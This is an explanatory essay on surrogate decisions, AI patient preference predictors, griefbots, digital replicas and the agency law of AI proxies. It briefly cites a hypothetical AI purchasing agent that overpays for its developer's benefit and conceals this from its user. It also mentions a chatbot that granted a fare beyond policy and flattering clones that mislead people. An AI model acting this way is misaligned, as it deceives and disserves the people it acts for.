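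Surrogates also tend to be confident. *I Wish I Knew* compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the wish. More than 80% of respondents felt they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, and these respondents were right more often than the rest. But only 35% answered the hardest question correctly, so at least 45% of respondents must have felt they knew their partner's wishes well overall and still got that question wrong.

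Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians predicted patients' choices even less accurately than surrogates did, so doctors are not an obvious substitute. The researchers also suspect that surrogates predict less accurately at a real bedside, where they are frightened and have to absorb medical facts quickly.

### Patients change their answers

Surrogates' mistakes would be easier to excuse if patients' own answers were unstable, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that the patient would not repeat. Two reviews seem to disagree about how unstable the answers are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that in 17 of 24 studies, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies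 of 5,711 patients and found that in ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Part of the disagreement comes from how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if they changed their answer even once, and some of their studies asked as many as seven times. Suppose every patient has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If researchers ask twice, 18% of patients will give two different answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If they ask seven times, 52% will change at least once (1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷), even though no one's preference has changed. Murali and colleagues did find more change in studies that asked more often, with about seven percentage points more unstable patients for each extra round of questions among the 15 best studies.

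Other changes are probably real. In one study in the review, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards preferring quality of life over length of life. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. A surrogate who heard such a patient ask for "everything" has to decide whether the patient would still have asked for it if they had understood that it would not cure them.

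*The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* indicates how well a patient's earlier answer predicts a later one. Researchers asked 104 patients to choose between care that prolonged life and care that kept them comfortable. A month later, 81% made the same choice. Surrogates' 68% accuracy looks less poor compared with 81% than with 100%, but the comparison is rough because the surrogates faced different questions and were not predicting a month ahead.

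Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise rather than rely on wishes recorded earlier. That is good advice while the patient can speak, but an old answer may be all we have for S. That answer deserves more weight if S refused treatment, since Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it.

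### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether doctors could predict a patient's wishes without knowing anything about the patient. They used surveys of Americans to write a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. They tested the rule on the cases from the earlier studies that involved life-saving treatment and had enough data. On those cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% for surrogates across all the cases, probably because these cases were easier than the ones left out.

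Surrogates can match the rule's average accuracy and still know something particular about the patient, though the result is embarrassing for people who had known the patients for years. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, so it is right about those 80 and wrong about the other 20. Surrogates could also be right about 80 patients if they recognised 12 of the 20 who want treatment and misjudged 12 of the 80 who don't. A patient with unusual wishes would be much better off with the surrogates.

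A more detailed predictor might recognise some of those patients too. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to this 2007 work, but Annette Rid and David Wendler, who formally proposed the patient preference predictor in 2014, usually get the credit. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and about characteristics such as their age, religion, education and values. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

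*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working preference predictor based on machine learning. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

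This is the most direct comparison so far between a model and the people who would make the decision, but it covers only one treatment. The models had also learned from other people's answers to the same question, and the partners had never seen those answers. The 70.6% result also has to be judged against the share of participants who wanted resuscitation, since always giving the more common answer might have done nearly as well.

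### A model of one patient

Critics objected to the patient preference predictor even if it were accurate. They argued that a decision about S should depend on her own values and reasons, not on what other women in their twenties tend to prefer. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded with a proposal for a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

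A group at the National University of Singapore has built an early prototype that learns a person's priorities by presenting a series of scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system. This is promising, but it does not yet justify preferring the model to a spouse, because nobody asked the participants' relatives the same questions. The figure would also be weaker evidence if participants saw the system's recommendation before deciding whether they agreed with it.

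In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that even a well-built P4 faces a dilemma. If the patient's emails show what she would want, her family can read them, and the model is unnecessary. If they don't, the model will still answer, using patterns from its general training, which makes it a population predictor that sounds like the patient. Her relatives might not be able to tell which had happened, and they might trust the answer because they recognise her turns of phrase, even though her phrasing is no evidence of her views on feeding tubes.

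Training also removes context that a reader would want. A remark like "just shoot me if I end up like that" means something different in a letter to a sister after a funeral than in a joke about a dull meeting. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements in the patient's own words and show each one with its date, source and context, sorted by whether it supports or opposes a treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements mean.

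The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. A patient may have left forty remarks about independence, pain and religion, none of which settles the matter alone, and a model might weigh them together better than an exhausted family could. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) argues, in reply to other critics, that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. For example, it might cite an email in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. But a language model can also invent an email, so the family would need to see the original. A P4 that always produced the original would also have the main advantage of Marchegiani's tool.

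Both sides also misuse the 85% accuracy score of the interview-based twins built by Park, Zou and colleagues. The score is normalised to allow for people's own inconsistency: it is the share of answers the twins got right divided by the share people repeated when asked again. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 with similar accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. Marchegiani replies that the twins worked differently from a P4, but she too treats their score as the share of preferences they got right. If patients repeat 80% of their answers about treatment, a surrogate who gets 68% right also has a normalised accuracy of 85%. The two scores come from different questions, so this doesn't show that surrogates are as good as the twins, but it removes the apparent gap.

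### Testing the right thing

Nobody can fully validate a P4, because the patients who need one cannot confirm its answers. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions have the same problem. Even a patient who recovers may not be able to say whether a prediction was right, because the illness may have changed what she wants. The best available test is to give healthy people hypothetical cases and compare how well models and relatives predict their answers. Researchers could also ask people who are about to lose capacity what they want, and test whether their answers can be predicted from earlier data alone.

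These tests use the patient's stated choice as the criterion. The philosopher Ben Schwan questioned whether a P4 should predict that choice, and Earp and colleagues agreed with him that it shouldn't. They give the example of a patient who always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. She is now unconscious, and the drugs could save her life. Refusing them on her behalf would be absurd if she had wanted to live. They want a P4 to find the treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have chosen a different one.

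That seems right, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to use. The usual test would mark a model correct for predicting her refusal and wrong for following her values instead. Relying on her values also gives whoever interprets them a good deal of freedom. A son who wants his mother treated could call her refusal a phobia, while his sister calls it a considered decision. A researcher could test this better by asking people, while they can still answer, which of their own choices they would want a surrogate to overrule.

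Another objection, which critics raise in Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, is that relatives and doctors might feel obliged to follow an accurate P4 even if they thought something else was best for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to use it, unless the patient had wanted it. They add that disagreeing with the model might help relatives notice that they are arguing for what they themselves need. It might, but a daughter who has read that her father would probably want to die can't easily forget it.

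Some critics would rather spend the effort on advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life treatment. One suggestion is to combine the two approaches by having a P4 draft a directive while the person is well and letting her correct it. She would then judge the model herself before anyone had to rely on it, though she should answer the hardest questions before reading the draft.

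### Replicas of the dead

A dead person, unlike an unconscious patient who may wake up, can never object to how an AI represents them. Companies already sell griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate someone who has died, usually by drawing on messages and recordings the person left. Annoni and colleagues list several of these companies, including Eternos, which claims to ensure that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity".

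In one well-known case, Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from her saved conversations with her best friend after he died in a traffic accident. She later founded the company behind the Replika app. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe the chatbot as impressive. Kuyda could judge how well it matched the friend who used to write to her, but his parents might have found it strange because it had learned from what he wrote to Kuyda.

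A replica is easier to test while the person is alive. Daniel Dennett, for example, could answer the same questions as his imitation. Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett consented to the replica on condition that no third party got access to it and that it did not outlive him. Its makers deleted it after his death. If they had kept it, it could have continued producing opinions about AI systems that Dennett never saw, and he could not have corrected it.

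When a person has died, researchers can withhold some of their old letters from a replica and check whether it predicts the contents, and friends can say whether it sounds right. Neither test covers a question that arose only after the death, such as what a grandmother would have thought of her grandson's wife. Relatives may have a good idea of the answer, but they are in the same position as a surrogate, with even less hope of finding out whether they were right.

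Using a replica may also affect the memories that people judge it by. Karpus and Strasser describe an art project in which a group called Laokoon reconstructed a woman's life from five years of her Google searches and had an actress play her. When the woman met the actress, she found the reconstruction strikingly accurate in many places, but she eventually insisted on stopping because her memories were getting mixed up with the performance. If this can happen to someone hearing about her own life, a widower who talks to a griefbot every night may gradually start to remember his wife as the griefbot portrays her. He would then find it more and more convincing, whether or not it had improved.

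### Christopher Pelkey's statement

In May 2025, an Arizona court sentenced the man who shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Pelkey's family played the court a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him addressed his killer in an imitation of his voice. It said that the two might have been friends in another life, and that he believed in forgiveness. The video stated that it was AI-generated. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script.

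The judge said he loved the video and felt that the forgiveness was genuine. He sentenced the killer to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecutors had requested, so the video does not seem to have led to much leniency.

If Wales had told the court "I think my brother would have forgiven you", everyone would have understood that she was giving her opinion. The video expressed the same opinion in the first person, with Pelkey's face and voice. Even a perfect likeness would not have made the opinion more likely to be true, because the forgiveness came from Wales and not from the software. Telling the court that the video was AI-generated did not fully solve this problem, because a listener might still suppose that the software had worked out what Pelkey would have said from a record of his life.

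Wales may well have been right about her brother. She wanted the maximum sentence herself, so she was not simply using him to argue for her own wishes. A video in which he demanded the punishment his family wanted would have deserved more suspicion. The judge also thought the forgiveness fitted what he had heard about Pelkey's character from people who knew him, and their accounts were better evidence than the video. But nobody knows how often relatives are right about forgiveness, and surrogates in the medical studies, who were also sincerely trying to say what someone else would want, were wrong about a third of the time.

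It is hard to see who would have contested the statement. Pelkey's other relatives and friends knew him well enough to do so, but a grieving family may be reluctant to argue in public about what he would have said. The defendant had no reason to dispute being forgiven. He would have had good reason to object if the likeness had asked for the harshest sentence, but he had met Pelkey only in their fatal confrontation and would have known almost nothing about Pelkey's character.

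Anyone who did object would need evidence from outside the video. They could look for messages in which Pelkey discussed forgiveness, or ask how he had treated people who wronged him. Marchegiani's idea of showing a patient's own words with their dates and context would work here too, provided they also looked for contrary remarks. Even a long record of forgiving people would leave some doubt about whether he would have forgiven his killer.

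How much evidence to demand depends on what the replica is for. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems should be judged by their particular use, and that values such as transparency and authenticity matter more in some settings than in others. At a memorial service, the same video would mainly have comforted people who already knew Pelkey. At the sentencing, it was played to a judge who had never met him and was deciding how long another man would spend in prison. Wales could have read some of her brother's own messages to the court, and then said in her own voice what she believed he would have told his killer.

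## Who has the right to decide that a proxy speaks for someone?

Unlike Christopher Pelkey, who was dead when his sister scripted a video of him, a living person can object to an AI version of herself. It would be strange if she first had to prove that it was inaccurate. Suppose a man builds a chatbot from a colleague's emails so that he can ask it questions while she is on holiday. Her friends say it writes exactly as she does, and it predicts her answers well, but she wrongly thinks it sounds nothing like her. She can still reasonably tell him to delete it, just as she could forbid him to sign her name even if his forgeries were perfect.

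A person's friends may be better than she is at judging whether a chatbot resembles her, but recognizing how she writes doesn't give them the authority to decide whether the chatbot may speak for her.

### Refusing an accurate copy

Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, defends a right of this kind using a story from *Star Trek*. An engineer asks the ship's computer to simulate a scientist, Leah Brahms, to help with a technical problem, and he becomes attached to the simulation. The computer has good reason to hold her professional records, but Brahms never agreed to let anyone turn them into a companion, and she is angry when she finds out.

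In Young's hardest case, someone simulates a woman, talks to the simulation once in private and deletes it, and she never learns that it existed. Young thinks this still infringes the woman's authority over her own identity, though only weakly. Her right to that authority holds by default, but satire, research or therapy can sometimes outweigh it.

Kirkpatrick (2026) makes a similar argument about synthetic images and recordings in *Deepfakes at face value*. A trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner of the house, and Kirkpatrick argues that someone who makes a pornographic deepfake likewise wrongs the person in it, even if nobody else could ever discover it. Kirkpatrick admits to an "intuition stalemate" with readers who see such a deepfake as an extension of private fantasy.

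The case for refusing a proxy doesn't depend on resolving that stalemate. A proxy sends messages to other people, who may take them as the words of the person it represents and act on them. That person therefore has much more at stake than someone whose simulation nobody else will see.

Another objection is that the law rarely bans something only because it is wrong in principle. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* notes that people often regard such bans as paternalistic. Paternalism means protecting people from their own choices, so it would not be paternalistic to stop the woman's colleague from making a proxy of her against her will, though it might be to forbid her to have one.

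Current law gives her some protection. Young describes Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers simulations of a person's voice, and California's rules on some contracts for digital replicas and on unauthorised replicas of dead celebrities. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create rights over highly realistic replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It passed a Senate committee in June 2026 but had not become law when Young's paper appeared in October. Denmark has drafted a similar law.

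These measures mostly concern how a person looks and sounds, so they may not help someone whose colleague has copied only her writing. European data-protection law might help her, because it restricts the reuse of personal data collected for another purpose. The EU's AI Act has rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI, but as Young points out, disclosure doesn't settle whether anyone had permission to use the copied person's identity.

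### Approving a flattering one

A person can have the right to refuse a proxy and still misjudge how accurate it is. Imagine a freelance editor who is slow to reply and rather curt, but whose proxy answers enquiries within minutes and never loses patience. He reads a few of its conversations, decides that this is what he is like on a good day, and approves it. A client chats with the proxy for a week, hires him, and then gets slow, one-line replies for three months.

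The editor had the right to let the proxy speak for him, but his approval could not make it represent him accurately. The client had never agreed to be misled, so appealing to the editor's autonomy can't settle the client's complaint.

People seem to want their own proxies to be flattering and everyone else's to be honest. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about AI clones that would post, comment and chat on a person's behalf. Fourteen of them discussed having clones of their own. Six of those 14 each invited three friends and supplied 100 messages, which the researchers used to build a simple chatbot with GPT-4. The 18 friends each talked to their friend's clone for five minutes, knowing it was a clone, and the six then read the conversations.

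Most participants who discussed their own clones wanted to appear only in a positive light. But when participants considered dealing with someone else's clone, they preferred one that showed the person's real character.

One friend asked a clone to name the worst film it had ever watched. It answered *The Room*, a popular choice online, but the friend knew the real person had never seen it. A new acquaintance would probably have believed the clone. Several participants expected a clone to shape their impression of someone more if they didn't know that person well, so a clone may most easily mislead the people least able to correct it.

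The people with clones said that if one misbehaved, they would take responsibility and sort things out directly. But they might not hear about it, because the people interacting with the clones said they would usually ignore a mismatch unless it was serious and they were close to the person. The editor could therefore disappoint many clients and receive very few complaints.

The participants were all under 35 and were mostly reacting to sketches of imaginary products. They might act less admirably after a real embarrassment. Still, the conflict between what they wanted from their own clones and from other people's is easy to believe.

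Everyone makes an effort with strangers, and the editor doesn't owe clients a list of his faults. Nobody would object if he called himself friendly on his website, because clients know how to read such claims. But a week of conversation with his proxy feels like experience of the man himself. Most of the problem would disappear if the proxy told clients that it replies faster than he does.

### The habitual self and the preferred one

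The editor may sincerely want to be more patient than he usually is. He is freer to choose between this preferred self and his habitual self when a proxy acts for him than when it describes him.

If a man means to stop at two drinks but usually orders a third, his proxy can order two without harming anyone. Similarly, the employee in the ASPECT study who talked a lot in meetings but wasn't comfortable doing so could reasonably ask for a quieter proxy. But if a doctor asks the man's proxy how much he drinks, the correct answer is three, even if he wishes he drank less.

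Promises are more awkward because a proxy may make them based on who a person would like to be, but whether they are kept depends on how she usually behaves. Suppose a woman would like to be more involved in her son's school, and her proxy accepts a place on a committee. If she stopped attending the last three committees she joined, the other parents will end up doing her share of the work. The proxy may have represented her values perfectly, but it should have asked her before committing her time.

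A clone could also change the person it represents. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants expected to behave more like their clones, either to improve themselves or to appear consistent. One was comfortable with this if people adopted only traits they "wanted to work on anyways". Another wondered whether they would still be acting as themselves. If people did change this way, the clone would score higher on a fidelity test a year later, even though it had got no better at imitating them.

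### Whose belief counts in agency law

Agency law deals with people who act for others, and it has long had to balance the interests of the person represented, called the principal, against those of outsiders. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. It is a summary of judge-made law, not a statute, but courts often follow it.

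Suppose a woman asks her nephew to sell her piano for at least $2,000. An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to do it. So the nephew has actual authority to accept $2,100, even if she secretly hoped for more, but not to accept $1,700.

Suppose she has told a buyer that her nephew is handling the sale and that whatever he agrees is fine. The buyer doesn't know about the minimum price and reasonably believes that the nephew can accept $1,700. The nephew has apparent authority, so a sale at that price binds her. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes and apparent authority on what the outsider reasonably believes, but in both cases the belief must come from something the principal said or did.

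If she had said nothing to the buyer, the nephew would have had no authority to sell at $1,700, but she could still have ratified the sale by accepting it afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* describes this as a one-sided expression of assent that binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

| Basis for binding the principal | Whose view counts | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
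| Actual authority | The agent's reasonable belief about what the principal wants | When the agent acts |
| Apparent authority | The outsider's reasonable belief, if it comes from the principal's conduct | When the outsider deals with the agent |
| Ratification | The principal's own decision | After the agent has acted |

None of these rules requires the nephew to do what his aunt would have done. She might ratify the sale because she thinks $1,700 is a good price, or because she can't face an argument with the buyer. Her ratification is therefore good evidence that she has accepted the deal, but not that she would have made it herself.

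A convincing imitation does not create authority. If a criminal clones a woman's voice and sells her piano over the phone, the buyer may be sure that he is dealing with her. But she did nothing to cause that belief, so the criminal has no apparent authority. Under the Restatement, she could be liable to a buyer who justifiably relied on the belief if she had carelessly caused it, or had known of it and taken no reasonable steps to correct it.

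A principal can usually withdraw an agent's actual authority at any time, even if she promised not to. But apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for her. A person who switches off her proxy should therefore tell the people it has been dealing with, particularly if someone else could turn it back on.

A person's death ends her agent's actual authority once the agent knows of it, so a griefbot cannot sell a dead woman's piano on her behalf, however well it imitates her. Permanent loss of capacity generally has the same effect unless she has signed a document that provides otherwise. Such a document is one way for a relative to get authority over her affairs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also mentions agency of necessity, which can arise without the principal's consent only in narrow circumstances.

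### When the agent is software

These rules don't apply directly to an AI proxy. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that software doesn't consent to anything. Kleinberger writes in a textbook on agency (2011) that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent.

Actual authority is the hardest of the three to adapt, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to have a reasonable belief. A court could instead ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instructions. But a human assistant can also pay for mistakes. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent whose principal allows $100 for overnight delivery. If the agent spends $150 without authority, he may owe the extra $50. A program has no money, so its user, its developer or the delivery company bears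 the loss.

Apparent authority is easier to adapt, since it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed. If a woman tells buyers that her proxy handles her sales, they have good reason to trust its answers whether or not it is a legal person. Riedl and Desai mention an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, Air Canada, to compensate the passenger, although the tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority.

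The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which the recipient of an unauthorised text message from a marketing company claimed that five other businesses had ratified it. The court applied the rule that nobody can ratify an act unless whoever did it was an agent. Taken literally, this rule could prevent anyone from ratifying what a program did. But the woman could probably avoid the problem by making the same offer again herself.

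Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, using software as an "electronic agent" does not by itself invalidate a contract, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. That condition leaves the difficult cases open, because the parties will disagree most about attribution when a proxy has done something its owner never expected.

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, expects people to hold owners responsible for what their proxies do. Suppose an owner tells a proxy which candidate to vote for in a council election, and the candidate withdraws. The proxy has to abstain or guess, and the owner will answer for a choice they may not have made. Sweeney treats this as a reason to be wary of such proxies.

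Anyone who has to answer for a proxy should be able to stop it, which is a good reason to let people refuse to have one. But that responsibility also limits what an owner can do after the proxy has acted. If she could cancel any deal by saying "I would never have agreed to that", she could keep the good deals and leave everyone else with the losses from the bad ones.

Her approval also counts for less if the proxy has kept something from her. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys it at the higher price because its developer has an arrangement with that seller. The user sees a purchase within her limit and is satisfied. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent excuses a human agent's disloyalty only if the agent has told her the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement. An AI proxy's owner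 needs the same information before her approval shows that the proxy served her well.

### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

Ethicists have tried to set out when a digital copy of a person is acceptable. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, summarise five conditions that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024:

- The person has consented.
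- The duplicate does at least some good.
- People know that they are dealing with a duplicate.
- Its makers have taken steps to prevent foreseeable harm.
- The situation does not call for the real person.

Danaher and Nyholm meant these conditions to be sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, but not necessary. For example, a parody made without consent fails the first condition but could still be acceptable.

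The conditions do not include accuracy. If the editor's proxy tells clients that it is software, it could meet at least four of them while giving clients entirely the wrong idea of him. That wrong idea matters only under the fourth condition, as a possible harm. This is sensible for a proxy that only quotes prices, because it doesn't have to resemble him. But somebody has to decide when a misleading impression becomes harmful, and the editor is a poor judge of that because he likes the impression.

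Fenwick and Jurcys cite critics who think the conditions miss some harms, such as a rare talent losing value once anyone can copy it. They themselves object that the conditions don't settle who owns the data behind a twin or how anyone would enforce the rules. They propose giving people "dominion" over that data, with enforceable rights to exclude others, authorise uses and share in the profits. Jurcys co-founded a company that sells personal-data technology, so he has a commercial interest in this idea.

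Dominion would give the woman on holiday a clear claim against her colleague. It is less clear how it would work for data that involves several people. Ten years of her messages include her friends' replies, and her friends may not want a model to learn from those replies. And if her twin has made agreements, her right to delete the twin should not extend to the only record of them.

Hurshman and colleagues (including Nyholm, Sweeney and Jurcys) base their more recent framework on harm and proportionality. Permission is one of its supporting values, but a framework based on harm cannot easily explain what is wrong with an unauthorised copy that harms nobody, which is the case Young and Kirkpatrick care about most.

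### What people on the other side can ask for

Someone who has to rely on a proxy can reasonably ask whether it is software, whom it represents and what it is authorized to agree to. Riedl and Desai note that disclosure matters in agency law partly because outsiders need to know whom they are doing business with.

Liu and colleagues' participants almost always wanted to know when they were talking to a clone. They reacted worst to ideas like "Undercover Rejection", in which a clone turns down invitations without revealing itself. Yet some were less keen to disclose their own clones, and most thought that disclosure should depend on the case. That view has some merit. People have always made polite excuses, and a host loses little if a kind refusal comes from a machine. But a client deciding whether to hire someone has a much stronger claim to know whether they are talking to a clone.

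People may also want to refuse to deal with a proxy at all. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that anyone entitled to use an online service should generally be able to send an authenticated AI agent instead, because delegating is a way to exercise their autonomy. This is reasonable for looking up train times, but much less convincing when the proxy is used to seek another person's attention, because that person has autonomy too.

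Several participants in Liu and colleagues' study said they would be displeased if a friend used a clone to keep in touch. One said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. These participants objected to the friend's lack of effort, so a more accurate clone would not have helped.

The Restatement says that if an agent performs an act that nobody can delegate, it does not count as the principal's performance. Friends may apply a similar rule to apologies. If Ruth hurts an old friend and sends her proxy to apologise, the friend can still say that Ruth has not apologised, even if the proxy had Ruth's full permission and used exactly the words she would have chosen.

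## What should be done when the judges disagree?

Ruth and her friend could agree about every word of the apology the proxy sent and still disagree about whether Ruth has apologised. Neither is wrong about the facts, but the friend thinks an apology should take Ruth some effort, and Ruth apparently doesn't.

Judges can also disagree because they know different things about the person, or because one of them is wrong. More evidence can correct a mistake, but it won't change what Ruth's friend expects of an apology. If a woman behaves differently with her colleagues than with her sister, neither view of her needs correcting, though her proxy may have to write differently to each.

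Child psychologists have faced this problem for decades, because they routinely ask parents, teachers and children about the same child and get different answers.

### Parents, teachers and children

*Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) describes two large reviews of how closely different informants' ratings of a child's problems agree. One, from 1987, combined 119 studies, and the other covered 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. Both found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants' ratings.

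Informants of the same kind agree much more closely. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 in the 1987 review, according to *Whose School Is Safe?* (2026). Two teachers see a child at the same school and probably have similar ideas about what counts as disruptive.

Adults and the people who know them agree somewhat more than children and their informants do. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* gives average correlations of 0.43 for emotional problems, 0.44 for behavioural ones and 0.68 for substance use when both answered matching questions. When the questions didn't match, the average for psychological problems in general was 0.30. Some disagreement may therefore come from asking people different things. If a company asks a woman whether she is happy with her proxy, and asks her friends whether it sounds like her, the answers may differ because the questions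 do.

Agreement also depends on what outsiders can see. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (Blatný, Koutná et al., 2026) compared 296 Czech pupils' self-ratings with their class teachers' ratings on four occasions. The average correlation for extraversion was 0.42. For neuroticism, roughly how anxious and easily upset someone is, it was only 0.01 for boys and 0.08 for girls. Pupils' and teachers' ratings of the importance of various social skills were mostly unrelated. *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales* (2026), a study of 5,224 German adolescents and their parents, likewise found more agreement about observable behaviour than about inner difficulties.

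None of these figures shows who was right. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (2026) points out that a teacher's ratings may match an outside criterion well and still agree only modestly with a parent's.

### When a disagreement is informative

Researchers often say that they consult several informants because each sees something different, then use statistics that treat the differences as error. De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports*, criticise this inconsistency and propose an alternative, the Operations Triad Model. It distinguishes three situations:

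- **Converging operations:** the informants' reports lead to the same conclusion.
- **Diverging operations:** the reports differ because the behaviour differs, for example between home and school.
- **Compensating operations:** the reports differ because an informant is unreliable, or because of how the researchers collected the reports.

A 2009 study shows how parents and teachers can contradict each other without either being wrong. Observers watched young children with a parent and with an unfamiliar examiner. Children reported as disruptive only by their parents tended to be disruptive with the parent, and those reported only by their teachers tended to be disruptive with the examiner. Averaging the two reports would have described a mildly disruptive child, which is not what either the parent or the teacher had seen.

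Thinking harder about context can even increase disagreement. In another experiment, mothers and teenagers learned to consider particular settings, such as parties or shopping trips, before reporting how much the mothers knew about the teenagers' activities. Their reports differed more than they did without the training.

De Los Reyes and colleagues want researchers to predict an informative disagreement in advance, presumably because people can find a reason for almost any disagreement afterwards. Researchers should then check that each informant's ratings are reliable and relate sensibly to other measures, and that everyone answered the same questions on the same scale. They also need independent evidence that the behaviour varies as the reports suggest. If any check fails, they should test whether error explains the disagreement. If it does, they can combine the reports or drop an unreliable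 one.

The same checks could work for a proxy. Suppose a woman's colleagues think her proxy is too gentle, while her sister thinks it is just right. An evaluator might predict that she is blunter at work, then count how often she softens refusals in her messages to her colleagues and to her sister. If she softens them equally often with both, the judges must disagree for some other reason.

De Los Reyes and colleagues (2022) call the case that disagreement is informative "open and shut", at least for young people's mental health. That seems too strong. Much of the evidence in the 2013 review concerned disruptive children, whose parents and teachers see them in clearly different settings. Some of the other studies show only that disagreement predicts an outcome. In one, adolescents in acute care were at particularly high risk of receiving antipsychotic drugs or locked seclusion if their parents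 had reported serious emotional problems but the adolescents had not. The parents may have noticed something real, or the staff may simply have believed them.

### What more judges can fix

De Los Reyes and colleagues quote two psychologists who see low agreement as an easy problem with a short solution: "Use more judges." If the disagreement is random error, this works. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how well:

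reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between any two judges' ratings. Reliability is the expected correlation between the average rating of these k judges and that of another k judges of the same kind. If r is 0.32, the reliability is 0.32 for one judge's rating, about 0.59 for the average of three judges' ratings, and about 0.82 for the average of ten.

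But ten judges can agree closely with another ten and still be wrong, because all twenty may share the same misconception. Suppose that half of the 0.32 comes from what the judges correctly know about people and half from misconceptions they share, perhaps because they know everyone only from work. If t is the half that comes from correct knowledge (0.16), the correlation between their average rating and the truth is

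accuracy = √t ÷ √(r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

One judge's accuracy is then 0.40, and ten judges together reach 0.64. Adding more judges brings their reliability close to 1, but their accuracy can't rise above 0.71.

Now suppose that five of the ten judges know people from work and five know them from home, and that the two groups' misconceptions are unrelated. These partly cancel out, so accuracy rises to 0.72. Ten judges from two parts of a person's life would therefore do slightly better than any number of judges from just one part.

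*A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment* (2003) recommends choosing informants so that one's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. For a proxy, that might mean asking a colleague, a relative and a client instead of three friends from school. Choosing judges this way won't help with a bias they all share, such as fondness for the person.

Yes-or-no verdicts need a different rule. Some researchers count a behaviour as present only if every informant reports it, and others if at least one does. Both rules would work poorly for proxies. In the IMPersona chats, people who knew someone judged the real person to be human 70.5% of the time and the best imitation 44.4% of the time. If three such judges erred independently, requiring all three to agree would mean accepting the real person only 35% of the time, while requiring just one to accept would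 let the imitation through 83% of the time. A majority vote would accept the real person 79% of the time and the imitation 42%, which is better than one judge but still far from reliable.

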